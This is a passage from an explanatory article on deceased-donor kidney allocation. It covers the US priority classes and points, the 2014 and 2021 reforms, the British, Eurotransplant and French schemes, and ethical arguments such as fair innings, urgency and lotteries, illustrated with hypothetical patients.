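|---|---|---|
| CPRA of 100, nearby and then nationwide | 1–4 | 1–4 |
| Past living donors, nearby | 5 | 5 |
| Registered before age 18, nearby | 6 | none |
| Medically urgent, nearby | 7 | 6 |
| CPRA of 99, then 98, nearby | 8–11 | 7–10 |
| Perfect tissue match | 12–26 if EPTS is 20 or below or the candidate is a child; otherwise 29–37 | 11–25 |
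| EPTS of 20 or below, nearby | 27–28 | none |
| Recent liver, heart or lung recipients whose kidneys have failed, nearby | none | 26 |
| Everyone else nearby | 38–39 | 27–28 |
| Registered before age 18, nationwide | 40 | none |
| EPTS of 20 or below, nationwide | 41–42 | none |
| Everyone else nationwide | 43 | 29–30 |
| Willing to take both of the donor's kidneys | none | 31–32 |

The table for KDPI 21 to 34 keeps the priority for children but drops the priority for low EPTS. Above KDPI 85, neither children nor past living donors have a class of their own, and medically urgent candidates move up to class 5.

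The class for recent recipients of other organs is a safety net. A liver, heart or lung recipient can qualify if their kidneys are failing between 60 days and a year after the transplant. This gives surgeons less reason to transplant a kidney along with the other organ when the patient's own kidneys might recover.

### Points

| Candidate's characteristic | Points |
|---|---|
| Waiting time | 1 per year, counted daily |
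| CPRA of 20–29 | 0.08 |
| CPRA of 60–69 | 0.81 |
| CPRA of 80–84 | 2.46 |
| CPRA of 90–94 | 6.71 |
| CPRA of 95 | 10.82 |
| CPRA of 97 | 17.30 |
| CPRA of 98 | 24.40 |
| CPRA of 99 | 50.09 |
| CPRA of 100 | 202.10 |
| One mismatch at HLA-DR, or none | 1, or 2 |
| Past living donor | 4 |
| Perfect tissue match, age 0–10, or 11–17 | 4, or 3 |
| Age 0–10, for a kidney with a KDPI below 35 | 1 |
| Distance from the donor hospital | up to 2 nearby, up to 4 farther away |

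A CPRA of 100 earns 202.10 points, as many as two centuries of waiting. These points almost never change the order, because nearly all candidates who receive them are in classes 1 to 4, where everyone has the same 202.10. CPRA points mainly affect the order for candidates with scores between 20 and 97. These candidates share a class with people who have few or no antibodies, and the points can move them past someone who has waited years longer.

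Past living donors get both a class and four points. The class helps them only when the donor hospital is nearby, while the points also count in the nationwide classes. For kidneys with a KDPI above 85, patients earn points only for waiting time and distance.

If two candidates in a class have equal points, the one who registered earlier comes first. In the highest classes, down to and including the medically urgent one, the computer sorts candidates by urgency before points. For example, among candidates with a CPRA of 100 in the same class, one who has no remaining way to have dialysis goes first.

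### What counts as medically urgent

The policy reserves urgent status for candidates who are losing the ability to have dialysis at all. OPTN (2020) describes them as at imminent risk of death for that reason. Other candidates do not qualify, even if they are very ill.

To qualify, the candidate must have exhausted the usual routes for dialysis or be medically unable to use them. These routes are the blood vessels of both arms and both legs, and the lining of the abdomen. The candidate must also be relying on a last-resort route, have exhausted one, or be unable to use one. Last-resort routes include a catheter through the liver or the lower back into the large vein that returns blood to the heart. Someone with advanced heart disease who can still have dialysis through an arm does not qualify.

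The patient's surgeon and kidney specialist certify the status in writing, and the hospital has seven business days to send the OPTN its evidence. The kidney committee reviews cases afterward and can refer a hospital to the committee that enforces professional standards. A patient can therefore receive a kidney because of this status before anyone outside the hospital has checked it.

Before 2021, a transplant program needed the agreement of the other transplant hospitals in its area to give a patient urgent priority. According to OPTN's *Addressing Medically Urgent Candidates in New Kidney Allocation Policy*, this became impossible once a circle around each donor hospital replaced the fixed areas, because there was no longer a standing group of hospitals to ask. A written definition of medical urgency replaced the judgment of colleagues whose own patients were competing for the same kidneys.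 The definition is probably more consistent, but it excludes patients who are in danger for a reason the committee did not list.

Urgent candidates still rank behind everyone with a CPRA of 100, including people on the other side of the country. The usual defense is that a candidate with a CPRA of 100 may have only one compatible donor in several years, whereas an urgent candidate without antibodies could accept the next suitable kidney. That is reasonable as long as another kidney arrives in time, but the ranking does not account for how likely that is.

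### Five candidates and two kidneys

Five hypothetical candidates illustrate how the tables work. Two are Ruth and Martin, introduced earlier, who have EPTS scores of 17 and 71. Sofia is 12 and registered a year ago. Elena is 50 and has a CPRA of 98. She lost an earlier transplant and has been back on dialysis for two years. Walter is 62 and has been on dialysis for nine years.

All five patients have the donor's blood type and attend the same hospital, 100 nautical miles from the donor. The table leaves out the 1.2 points each would get for distance. Nobody has a perfect tissue match, but Martin has no mismatch at HLA-DR, which adds two points. The others have two mismatches there and get no points for it. Only Elena has antibodies.

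| Candidate | Points | Class and place, KDPI 15 | Class and place, KDPI 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sofia | 1 | Class 6, first | Class 28, fifth |
| Elena | 2 + 24.40 = 26.40 | Class 11, second | Class 10, first |
| Ruth | 3 | Class 28, third | Class 28, fourth |
| Walter | 9 | Class 39, fourth | Class 28, second |
| Martin | 3 + 2 = 5 | Class 39, fifth | Class 28, third |

For the kidney with a KDPI of 60, the four candidates without antibodies rank in roughly the order most people would expect from a waiting list, with Walter first because he has waited longest. For the better kidney, Ruth ranks ahead of both Walter and Martin because her EPTS is below the cutoff, and Walter's six extra years of waiting only put him ahead of Martin.

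If no kidney arrives for 15 months, Ruth's EPTS will pass 20 percent, as calculated earlier. She will then join Walter and Martin in class 39 with 4.25 points, while Walter will have 10.25 and Martin 6.25. The wait would move her from third place to last for a kidney with a KDPI of 15.

A small difference in the donor's score can matter just as much. Sofia ranks first of the five if the KDPI is 34 and last if it is 35, though KDPI is too imprecise to tell two such kidneys apart. She may lose little by ranking last for a kidney with a KDPI of 60, since children need kidneys that will last for decades and her doctors might well decline it, but the loss is harder to dismiss when the KDPI is 35.

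Elena's rank depends on a laboratory judgment. If her program decided that one weak antibody was harmless and removed the antigen from her list, her CPRA might fall to 97. She would still have 19.3 points, more than twice Walter's total, but for the KDPI 15 kidney she would drop into class 39 and rank behind Ruth, who has three points.

Hard boundaries like these let the committee guarantee that a given group comes first, which is difficult when every factor is weighed against the others.

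### The 2014 reform

Most of these classes date from December 2014. OPTN had proposed the system in 2012 to improve survival after transplant, use more donated kidneys and widen access for candidates at a biological disadvantage. An earlier plan to rank candidates by the years of life they would gain had failed.

The treatment of antibodies changed most. The old rule gave four points to every candidate whose antibody percentage was 80 or more (OPTN, 2013), so a person who could accept one donor in five got the same number of points as a person who could accept one in a hundred. The sliding scale corrected this, though some candidates lost points. A candidate at 80 now gets 2.46 points, while one at 99 gets more than 12 times the old four.

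The same reform backdated waiting time to the start of dialysis, brought KDPI into the ranking and created the priority for low EPTS.

Stewart and colleagues, in *Changes in Deceased Donor Kidney Transplantation One Year After KAS Implementation* (2016), compared the years before and after the change. The share of transplants going to candidates with a CPRA of 99 or 100 rose from about 2 percent to about 13 percent. The number of these transplants then began to taper off, as one would expect when a new rule starts to clear a backlog of people who have waited a very long time. Transplants in which donor and recipient were more than 30 years apart in age fell by 23 percent, so longevity matching (directing the longest-lasting kidneys to the candidates expected to live longest) was having an effect. The share of transplants going to older people also fell.

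Kidneys also traveled more, because the new classes for a CPRA of 100 are national. The share that went to recipients outside the donor's local area rose from about a fifth to nearly a third, according to *Early Changes in Kidney Distribution under the New Allocation System*, by Massie and colleagues. Stewart and colleagues found longer cold times and more delayed graft function, but no significant change in the share of kidneys still working after six months, which is too short a period to show much about how long a kidney will last.

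The reform did not achieve its aim of using more kidneys. The non-use rate was 18.2 percent in 2013 and stayed the same or rose slightly over the next few years. A ranking rule has limited effect on non-use because it determines who gets the first offer, not whether a surgeon will accept it.

### The 2021 distance rule

Until 2021, the OPO's territory largely determined which patients were offered a kidney first. According to Washington University in St. Louis, the OPO looked for a match within its own service area and then within a larger region, and these areas varied in size and population. Two patients in neighboring cities could have very different chances of getting a kidney because an administrative boundary ran between them.

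On March 15, 2021, the OPTN replaced the areas with a circle around the donor hospital with a radius of 250 nautical miles (about 288 miles). Each circle covers about 260,000 square miles, almost the area of Texas. OPTN (2019) presented the circle as a consistent unit that would make access more equal.

Distance still counts inside the circle. A candidate at the donor hospital gets two points, and the number falls steadily to zero at the edge. Being 125 nautical miles farther away therefore loses a candidate as many points as a year of waiting adds. Beyond the edge, a separate scale starts at four points and reaches zero at 2,500 nautical miles. The jump from zero to four points rarely affects the ranking, because candidates inside and outside the circle are seldom in the same class.

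The circle replaced the old boundaries with a new one for each donor. If Walter's hospital were 251 nautical miles from the donor instead of 100, he would fall into class 43 for the KDPI 15 kidney and class 30 for the other. In both cases, every candidate inside the circle without special priority would rank ahead of him.

UNOS reported soon afterward that the policy was working as intended. Kidney transplants had risen by 22 percent, from 4,926 to 6,025, and the weekly average by 19 percent, from 331 to 395. The weekly figure is fairer because the totals and averages imply that the second period was slightly longer, though both were about 15 weeks. Even the 19 percent rise is weak evidence for the rule, because the number of donors was also growing. A wider circle could raise the total only by getting programs to transplant kidneys that would otherwise have gone unused.

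Non-use rose instead, from about 21 percent in 2020 to nearly 27 percent in 2022, according to the OPTN's annual data. The rule may have contributed, because kidneys that travel farther spend longer on ice and OPOs have to deal with many more hospitals. But over the same period, more donors were older or donated after circulatory death, and programs decline those kidneys more often. A simple comparison of years cannot separate these causes. The rule did weaken the link between a patient's chances and the OPO territory in which they had registered.

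### Britain: seven years of waiting puts a patient near the top

The UK scheme dates from September 2019 and has two tiers. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Kidney Transplantation* (2024), a patient enters Tier A by meeting any one of three conditions: antibodies against all donors in a reference pool of 10,000, the highest score for being hard to match, or seven years of waiting. Tier A patients come before all others and rank by difficulty of matching and waiting time. Other patients who need both a kidney and a pancreas come next, and everyone else is in Tier B.

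The seven-year rule would change the outcome for the invented candidates by putting Walter in Tier A, ahead of Ruth and Sofia, even for a kidney from a very young donor. Britain directs the best kidneys toward people with a long life expectancy, but patients who have waited seven years come first.

Patients in Tier B are ranked by points, starting with one point for each day of waiting. The scheme also sorts donors and recipients into four risk groups each and gives 1,000 points when their groups correspond. A patient in the highest-risk group gets none of these points for a kidney from a donor in the lowest-risk group. The US rule makes a comparable distinction only for the best fifth of kidneys. The British scheme matches across the whole range and also directs the weakest kidneys toward the patients with the poorest outlook.

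The rules count age again through a penalty equal to half the square of the age difference between donor and recipient. A gap of 10 years subtracts 50 points, equivalent to less than two months of waiting, while a gap of 40 years subtracts 800, equivalent to more than two years. The penalty grows gradually with the gap, so it doesn't suddenly remove a patient's chances at any particular age.

The ranking rules give younger patients more points for a good tissue match. For the best match, the formula is 1,200 × cos(age ÷ 18) + 2,300, with the angle in radians. A 20-year-old gets about 2,830 points and a 60-year-old about 1,120, a difference equal to the points earned in nearly five years of waiting. A 20-year-old will probably need another transplant, and each mismatched antigen may provoke antibodies that make the next donor harder to find.

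The scheme excludes the worst of its four levels of tissue match unless the patient is hard to match, whereas the US rule keeps poorly matched patients on the list but gives them fewer points.

### How new reference data changed the British order

The matchability score measures how hard a patient is to match. It is based on the number of donors in the reference pool who have the same blood group as the patient and a good tissue match. Statisticians divide the waiting list for each blood group into ten equal parts by that number. Patients in the hardest-to-match tenth score 10 and enter Tier A.

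In February 2024 NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs the scheme, updated the pool for the first time since 2019. By then, the scheme had found kidneys for many of the patients who were hardest to match. Because some patients must always make up the hardest tenth, the new tenth included people who were much easier to match than those in the previous one.

NHS Blood and Transplant's *Kidney Offering Scheme Tier A Simulations* reports that Tier A patients received 911 transplants in the 53 months before the update and 1,026 in the 22 months after it. The share of these recipients with antibodies to all donors fell from 35 to 12 percent. The number who had waited less than a year rose from 61 to 281, and only 24 percent of those 281 had antibodies to at least 95 percent of donors.

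According to the lay summary, some patients have received transplants quickly, ahead of others who had waited longer or were more disadvantaged. Transplants for Tier A patients with antibodies to all donors fell only from 5.9 to 5.5 a month, and those for patients who had waited seven years rose from 9.9 to 12.4. These figures suggest that the people who lost out were mainly those in Tier B, who now have more patients ahead of them.

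As of January 2026, the statisticians were simulating remedies. One would remove matchability from the Tier A conditions, three would also require a high level of antibodies, and another would count more kinds of tissue match when calculating the score. The work was going slowly, partly because it was hard to make the simulation of the current scheme behave like the real one. A routine data update had given these patients a higher priority without anyone voting for it, because the rule defined "hard to match" relative to other patients rather than by a fixed standard.

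### What the British scheme leaves to people

NHS Blood and Transplant's *Organ Offering Scheme Algorithms* states that clinicians make the final decision on every offer. This is also true in the US, but the British rules sometimes let a hospital choose the recipient as well.

When the donor is 70 or older and in the highest risk group, the scheme offers both kidneys to the hospital of the highest-ranked patient, which may give them to anyone on its own list. The scheme also has a fast track, which opens when seven hospitals have refused a kidney because of its quality (five if the donor is giving only kidneys). It also opens when a kidney that nobody has accepted has been cold for six hours, or three if the donor died of circulatory failure. All participating hospitals then receive the offer at once and have 45 minutes to reply. The kidney goes to the accepting hospital with the highest-ranked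 patient, but the hospital may again give it to a different patient.

A hospital may also keep a kidney that has already arrived if the intended recipient turns out to be unfit for surgery and no suitable Tier A patient is available. In a similar situation in the US, the OPO chooses whether to continue down the original ranked list or run a new one centered on the hospital that has the kidney.

The UK policy defines an urgent category only for children. A child who is losing dialysis access can have priority for the next kidney of a compatible blood group from a donor aged 60 or younger, after two clinicians from other hospitals have reviewed the case. For an adult whom the scheme treats unfairly, a doctor can apply to an exemptions panel made up of the kidney advisory group's chair and deputy, a representative of each of four regions, and a lay member. The panel votes within days and can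 award extra points. It can therefore respond to unforeseen cases, which the US definition of urgency does not allow for, but only if a doctor applies.

Other exceptions are for patients who are owed priority because of an earlier error or donation. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Summary of Prioritised Patients* lists people who lost out through an administrative error, past living donors who now need a kidney, and patients whose partner donated to someone else in an exchange but who never received a kidney in return. A named official must approve each case. In the US, past living donors have their own class, so they get priority automatically if the kidney is nearby and its KDPI is 85 or below.

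### Eurotransplant: a separate program for older donors

Eurotransplant allocates organs for Austria, Belgium, Croatia, Germany, Hungary, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Slovenia. It runs separate programs for kidneys from donors under 65 and kidneys from older donors.

In the main program, patients with very high levels of antibodies come first if the donor has only antigens that their laboratory has identified as safe. Patients with a perfect tissue match come next. Points determine the order of the rest. A full match has traditionally been worth 400 points and each year of dialysis 33.3, so a full match can offset 12 years of waiting. In the US, an adult can earn at most two points for tissue matching, equal to two years of waiting, although a perfect match also puts the patient in a higher priority class.

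Eurotransplant also gives points to patients in countries that have sent out more kidneys than they have received. These points have no medical purpose, but without them a country that always gave more than it got might leave the shared pool. The pool makes it easier to find a match for patients with rare tissue types.

The Eurotransplant Senior Program, which began in 1999, offers kidneys from donors aged 65 or older to recipients aged 65 or older. Older kidneys tolerate cold storage badly, so the program shortens their journey by ignoring tissue matching and looking for recipients near the donor hospital first. It ranks patients mainly by their time on dialysis. In Germany, patients aged 65 or older must choose between this program and the main one, which means either taking an older kidney sooner or waiting for a younger one.

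*Prospective Age-Matching in Elderly Kidney Transplant Recipients* (Frei and colleagues, 2008) followed patients in the senior program for five years. Their kidneys spent about 12 hours in cold storage, compared with 17 or more in the main program, and fewer recipients needed dialysis just after surgery. Rejection was 5 to 10 percent more common, as expected without tissue matching, but patients and kidneys survived about as long as in the comparison groups. The study was not a randomized trial, and the groups differed in other ways besides the program they used. Still, it suggests that the poorer matches did not cancel the benefit of transplanting kidneys sooner.

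The senior program has an explicit age requirement. The US rule does not, but age is the largest part of most people's EPTS, so a 62-year-old like Walter has almost no chance of getting priority for the best kidneys. Older patients in Eurotransplant countries have low priority for kidneys from younger donors, but in return they get a supply reserved for them, which older Americans do not have.

Doctors within Eurotransplant specify in advance what kinds of donor they would accept for each patient, and they can decline any offer. If several hospitals refuse a kidney or it risks going to waste, Eurotransplant can switch to a faster procedure in which hospitals propose their own patients.

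### France: a score that falls with travel time

The Agence de la biomédecine, France's public transplant agency, first gives priority to certain groups, including patients in immediate danger, some highly sensitized patients and children. It ranks the others by a score that combines time on dialysis, time on the list, tissue match, the age difference between donor and recipient, and the scarcity of compatible donors.

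France's agency uses travel time instead of a 250-mile circle. It reduces each patient's score according to the travel time between the donor's hospital and the patient's, slightly for a short trip and steeply for a long one. A patient with a very high score can receive a kidney from far away, while a patient with an average score will usually get one only from close by. Under this rule, moving Walter's hospital one mile farther from the donor would hardly change his score.

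This smoothness makes the score harder to explain. A US candidate can learn that they are in class 39 and see which groups come first, whereas a French patient's position depends on several curves multiplied together and changes with every donor. French doctors can refuse an offer, and after repeated refusals the agency can offer the kidney *hors tour* (out of turn) to a transplant team, which selects the recipient.

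## The moral dispute over fairness, urgency and medical benefit

Britain moves a patient who has waited seven years to the top tier of its list, while the United States gives candidates with a long life expectancy priority for its best kidneys. Medical facts can show how each rule affects patients, but not which rule is fairer. Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel (2009), in *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions*, argue that no medical criterion for allocation is free of values. For example, doctors can estimate how long someone will live after a transplant, but whether a longer life should give that person priority is a moral question.

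### What US law requires

The National Organ Transplant Act of 1984 calls for a computer system to match organs with patients "in accordance with established medical criteria". David Robinson, who studied how the OPTN rewrote the kidney rules, quotes the phrase in a talk for the research institute Data & Society. Congress also wanted extra consideration for patients whose biology makes it hard to get a transplant, according to the OPTN's *Proposal to Substantially Revise The National Kidney Allocation System*.

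The federal regulation known as the Final Rule requires the OPTN to rank candidates by medical urgency and to "achieve the best use of donated organs", as the National Academies quote it. The OPTN's policies must also be equitable and promote efficient placement, according to its *Ethical Considerations of Continuous Distribution in Organ Allocation*.

These aims conflict. The best use of a kidney might be to give it to the person who will live longest with it, but someone else may need it more urgently because they will die sooner without it. The regulation doesn't assign weights to the aims and leaves the policy to the OPTN. Under this same regulation, the OPTN ranks liver candidates by their risk of death and kidney candidates mainly by waiting time.

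The OPTN's ethics committee uses three principles: utility (the greatest net benefit to the community), equity (a fair pattern of benefits), and respect for patients' autonomy, which includes transparent rules. It holds that an ideal system would accommodate all three rather than pursue utility alone. This rules out systems built on a single principle but still allows many different rankings.

### Two patients and one kidney

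Walter, the hypothetical 62-year-old from the previous section, has spent nine years on dialysis and has no antibodies against potential donors. Grace is 30 and has spent two years on dialysis. A pregnancy left her with antibodies that rule out 90 percent of donors. A kidney of average quality has become available, and either could receive it.

*Fixing a Mismatch* (Giorgakis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) reproduces Wolfe and colleagues' projections of survival with and without a transplant, which are based on data from US patients listed in the 1990s. The table assumes that Grace and Walter are average for their age groups, 20 to 39 and 60 to 74.

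| | Grace | Walter |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 30 | 62 |
| Years on dialysis | 2 | 9 |
| CPRA | 90 | 0 |
| Expected years of life without a transplant | 14 | 6 |
| Expected years of life with a transplant | 31 | 10 |
| Gain | 17 | 4 |

Treatment has changed since the 1990s, and nine years of dialysis probably make Walter's outlook worse than the average. The gap between the two is large enough that the example holds even with considerable error.

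### Waiting time

Under first come, first served, the person who has waited longest gets the kidney. Persad and colleagues quote the American Thoracic Society, which defends the principle for intensive care beds as a "natural lottery". Nobody has to judge whose life matters more or whose prospects are better. Kidney patients have an additional argument for the principle. Years on dialysis are a harm in themselves, so Walter has already lost more to the shortage than Grace has.

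Persad and colleagues nevertheless reject first-come, first-served as flawed in practice. A queue favors people who hear about it early, travel easily and have no job or child care to work around, and well-off patients can join the lists of several hospitals. Counting waiting time from the start of dialysis weakens this objection.

It does not remove the objection, because candidates can also begin accruing waiting time before dialysis. Giorgakis and colleagues describe a 68-year-old who has never needed dialysis but outranks a 40-year-old who has been on it for five years. Ranking by waiting time then favors patients who were diagnosed early and declined slowly, whereas the argument from accumulated harm favors the 40-year-old.

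The OPTN's kidney committee objected instead that candidates differ in their ability to survive the wait. A rule based on waiting time gives kidneys to those who live long enough to reach the front of the list, and a patient who dies in the third year of waiting never receives one.

### Urgency

Sickest first means giving priority to the person with the worst prospects if untreated. Part of its appeal is the "rule of rescue", the conviction that we must save someone whose death is imminent. A more calculating defense is that a healthier patient may get another chance, while the sickest will not.

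Persad and colleagues argue that treating the sickest patients first works only if the shortage is temporary. When organs are always scarce, giving one to a healthier patient later means denying it to someone else. By then, the healthier patient may also be worse off than the sickest patient is today. They add that very sick recipients may gain little from a transplant, and that some hospitals have misrepresented patients' health to obtain organs. They call the principle "inherently flawed", a harsher judgment than they make of most other allocation principles.

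The argument against giving priority to the sickest patients is persuasive when applied to an entire kidney list. It is weaker against the narrow US exception for candidates who can no longer have dialysis, because giving such a patient the next kidney usually keeps the person behind them on dialysis for some months longer and only occasionally leads to that person's death.

### Life-years gained

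A planner who wants to maximize life-years gives the kidney to the person whose life it would extend the most. Harris (1985) is skeptical of this principle, but in *The Value of Life* he describes a case that makes it hard to reject. Two patients need the only place on a dialysis program, and each will die immediately without it. With dialysis, one would live six months and the other ten years. Both patients want to live equally strongly, but many people would choose the one who would live ten years.

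Maximizing the total years of life gained ignores who gets them. Harris compares a drug that gives 121,000 people one more month each with another that gives 1,000 people ten more years each. The first produces 121,000 months of life and the second 120,000, so a strict maximizer must prefer the first, though few people would. Persad and colleagues raise a related objection, asking why an extra year should go to someone who has already had many when it could go to someone who would otherwise die young.

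Harris also describes a "double injustice", in which one misfortune becomes the reason for another. For example, rescuers pass over an accident victim because he has terminal cancer and only months to live. Diabetes raises a similar problem in kidney allocation, since the disease that destroyed a patient's kidneys may also shorten the life a transplant could give and so lower the patient's priority.

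The Estimated Post-Transplant Survival (EPTS) score often ranks pairs of recipients in the wrong order, and it predicts survival only after a transplant. Estimating the life-years gained from a transplant also requires predicting survival without one, and both predictions are uncertain.

The separate aim of saving the most lives does not help to choose between Grace and Walter, because one kidney can save only one of them. It matters more when a patient needs several organs. Persad and colleagues criticize the US system for letting one person receive a heart, lungs and a liver that could have saved three people.

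### A fair share of life

According to the fair innings argument, everyone is entitled to a normal span of life, traditionally 70 years. Williams (1997), in *Intergenerational Equity*, defines the span in terms of health and describes an underlying feeling that anyone who falls short of it has been cheated and anyone who exceeds it is "living on borrowed time". Maximizing life-years also usually favors the young, but for a different reason. *QALYs and ageism* (2000) explains that a maximizer gives older people lower priority because they tend to gain less, whereas some philosophers would do so even if older people stood to gain just as much.

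Defenders of giving younger patients priority deny that it is comparable to discrimination by race or sex. Persad and colleagues point out that everyone who is 65 now was once 25, so a rule that favors 25-year-olds can treat everyone alike over their whole lives. Defenders also argue that a prudent person planning a whole life in advance would want the best treatment early, to improve the odds of reaching old age.

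Walter could reply that priority at 30 was useless to him because his kidneys worked then, so the rule only disadvantages him. But he had decades of health that Grace has not had, and on the fair innings view this is the difference that counts.

In his "anti-ageist argument", Harris denies that age matters at all. He reasons that none of us knows how long the rest of our life will be, and that we may value it equally whether we are 17 or 70. In his view, anyone who wants to go on living suffers the same injustice when others cut their life short, however much of it remained.

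Harris also finds an internal problem in the fair innings argument. If the threshold is 70, a 30-year-old and a 40-year-old have equal claims. But the 30-year-old can say that 40 years already seems a reasonable span to her. A 20-year-old can make the same argument against the 30-year-old, and repeating it lowers the threshold toward zero, so that the youngest person always has the strongest claim.

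Harris considers a reply that compares life to running a mile. If most people need seven minutes to finish, allowing someone four minutes is no fairer than allowing three, so 40 years may be no fairer an innings than 30. Harris thinks this is only half right, because people value the distance they have covered as well as finishing. He settles for a deliberately vague version, in which we may prefer someone who is clearly not nearing old age to someone who clearly is, and should choose arbitrarily when reasonable people would disagree. Longer lives make even this line harder to draw. Hazra and colleagues later challenged the idea that greater longevity places an unfair burden on the young.

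Persad and colleagues build their own system around complete lives. They give the highest priority to people between roughly 15 and 40, ahead of infants, because adolescents and young adults have received years of care and education and have formed plans that need a full life to carry out. They also count prognosis and the number of lives saved, and would use lotteries to decide close cases. Grace would rank high under this system, above very young children, whereas the US rules put children ahead of most adults for the better kidneys.

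### Patients who are hard to match

Persad and colleagues do not include priority for patients with many antibodies among the eight principles they examine. They treat antibody matching as part of prognosis, but equality of opportunity is the better defense of this priority. According to OPTN, candidates without antibodies received about 17 compatible offers a year in 2010, while those with a CPRA of 100 received 0.09, or one every 11 years. Candidates with a CPRA of 100 made up about 5 percent of the list but got less than 1 percent of the transplants.

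A rule based only on waiting time would treat highly sensitized patients the same as everyone else and leave most of them without a kidney. OPTN found that younger, female and African American candidates were more likely to be this sensitized, with a CPRA of 95 or above.

Giving priority to hard-to-match patients disadvantages other patients. Someone who is hard to match because of an earlier transplant may get a second kidney before another person gets a first. Long-distance offers can also fail when a final blood test reveals a reaction to the donor's tissue. OPTN counted one such refusal for every 3.5 successful transplants among offers from outside the local area to candidates with a CPRA of 98 or more.

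The principle also doesn't determine how much help is enough. The old four-point bonus gave too much help to candidates with a CPRA just above 80, who received transplants at more than twice the rate of candidates with no antibodies. For those near 100, even a huge number of points would have helped little, because too few nearby donors were compatible. They needed access to donors from a wider area, which the 2014 rules gave them.

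### Equal chances

Persad and colleagues accept a lottery as one part of a fair system because it is quick, needs little information and is hard to corrupt. They object to using it alone because it would give a person who could gain 40 years of life the same chance as a person who could gain four months.

The philosopher John Broome has a theory of what makes a lottery fair. In *Selecting people randomly* (1984), he argues that utilitarianism cannot adequately explain when we should choose at random. In his theory, as Piller describes it in *Treating Broome Fairly*, a claim is a reason to give a person something because we owe it to them, and fairness means treating equal claims equally. This implies that if Grace and Walter have equal claims to one kidney, the only perfectly fair course is to give it to neither.

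On Broome's account, if two patients have equal claims to one kidney, perfect fairness would require giving it to neither. That would waste the kidney, and the benefit of using it outweighs perfect fairness. A lottery restores some fairness by giving both patients an equal chance, though only one gets the kidney, so Broome considers it the second-best solution. A greater good can also outweigh the fairness of a lottery. In *Kamm on fairness*, Broome (1998) holds that tossing a coin is the fair way to choose between saving five people and saving one, but that we should save the five anyway.

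Whether Grace and Walter have equal claims depends on what they have a claim to. Piller observes that the young have a stronger claim to a reasonably long life, if people have such a claim, but that age makes no difference if the claim is to treatment when they are ill.

When claims are unequal, each should be satisfied in proportion to its strength, which for a single kidney suggests a weighted lottery. But someone must choose the weights, and the lottery would be fair only to people who already agreed on what makes a claim strong. Grace has an 81 percent chance if the weights are based on expected gains, while Walter has an 82 percent chance if they are based on years on dialysis.

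### How the principles rank Grace and Walter

| Principle | Who goes first | What would reverse the order |
|---|---|---|
| Longest time on dialysis | Walter, 9 years to 2 | Grace started dialysis at 20 |
| Sickest first, by expected life without a transplant | Walter, 6 years to 14 | Grace loses her last means of having dialysis |
| Most life-years gained | Grace, 17 years to 4 | Another disease limits Grace's gain to 3 years |
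| Fair innings, by how far short of 70 each would die without a transplant | Grace, 26 years short to 2 | Grace could expect to reach 69 on dialysis |
| Hardest to match | Grace, CPRA of 90 to 0 | Walter has a CPRA of 98 |
| Equal lottery | Neither | Nothing, unless someone weights the chances |

Which patient the fair innings argument favors depends on the version used. Both patients are under 70, so a simple threshold gives them equal claims. If the aim is for as many people as possible to reach 70, Walter should get the kidney, because it would take him from 68 to 72 but Grace only from 44 to 61. Grace comes first only if priority depends on the size of the shortfall, or if 62 already counts as nearing old age.

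The current US rule combines several of these principles. For a kidney with a KDPI of 60, Walter narrowly leads with nine points, all for waiting, while Grace has 8.71, two for waiting and 6.71 for her antibodies. If she had one mismatch at HLA-DR instead of two, she would gain a point and pass him. For a kidney with a KDPI of 15, Grace goes first because her EPTS is low.

The quality of the kidney also matters morally. Giorgakis and colleagues report that half of kidneys with a KDPI of 20 or below still work after about 11.4 years, compared with 5.6 years for those above 85. Walter might get most of his expected benefit from the weaker kidney, but Grace would probably outlive it and need a second one from the common supply. From 2003 onward, the OPTN tried to find a rule that took this into account.

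### The Life Years From Transplant proposal

In 2003 the OPTN's board ordered a full review of kidney allocation, and a year later it asked for a study of "net lifetime survival benefit". Robinson describes the waste that prompted this, with young, healthy kidneys often going to much older patients while young patients received weaker ones and later needed another transplant.

The committee's first answer was Life Years From Transplant, or LYFT. In outline, the calculation was:

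LYFT = expected years of life with this kidney − expected years of life on dialysis without it

On the averages above, LYFT would be 17 for Grace and 4 for Walter. The computer would have to recalculate LYFT for every donor because its first term depends on the kidney.

SRTR simulated the effect. According to Robinson, the share of transplants going to people in their twenties would have tripled, and the share going to people over 50 would have fallen by about half.

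In February 2007 hundreds of surgeons, nurses, patients and donors met in Dallas to discuss the plan. Clive Grawe, a 54-year-old traffic engineer from Los Angeles, had polycystic kidney disease, an inherited condition that gradually destroys the kidneys. He argued that LYFT could punish him for taking good care of himself, because he would need a transplant later in life and so have lower priority. His daughters had inherited the disease and faced the same prospect.

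As Grawe's objection shows, two people with the same disease would get different priority because one had managed to delay its effects, and the careful patient would come second. This would be odd, even though a supporter of fair innings could reply that the extra healthy years were already a benefit.

People with disabilities and other chronic illnesses also had reason for concern, because LYFT favored candidates with fewer other diseases and so repeated Harris's double injustice. The problem would be worse if planners also adjusted years of life for their quality. Persad and colleagues cite a British measure that counts ten years with moderately impaired mobility as 8.5 years in perfect health, though a person who has adapted to a wheelchair may value another year as much as anyone else does. Broome (1994) examines the same conflict in *Fairness versus doing the most good*, using the treatment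 of disabilities in Oregon's health rationing plan. A formula that counts only survival avoids judging the quality of a disabled person's life, but it still reduces that person's chance of a kidney whenever the disability is associated with a shorter life.

Robinson says the committees rejected LYFT because the simulations made its effect on older patients so clear, and that they abandoned it after the Dallas meeting. But OPTN's own timeline shows that it was still asking for comments on LYFT in September 2008 and held another public forum on it in January 2009.

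OPTN also gives more practical reasons for dropping LYFT. Critics found that it used too many variables and that a candidate's priority could change greatly between offers. Transplant programs would have had to keep everyone's medical tests up to date, since any candidate on their lists might come near the top. Both accounts may be right, but Grawe's speech did not by itself end the proposal.

The committee also simulated a less strict version, which divided candidates into five bands by LYFT and kidneys into five bands by quality, then offered each kidney first to candidates in the corresponding band. Waiting times differed greatly between the bands, so the committee abandoned this version too.

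### Age matching and the top 20 percent

The committee turned to age because it was simpler. Under a plan published in February 2011, the best 20 percent of kidneys would go first to candidates with the longest expected survival. For the other 80 percent, candidates within 15 years of the donor's age would have priority. Robinson says the aim was to keep everyone's chance of a transplant the same and change only which kidney they got. That answered the main objection to LYFT, though older patients would have received more of the older kidneys.

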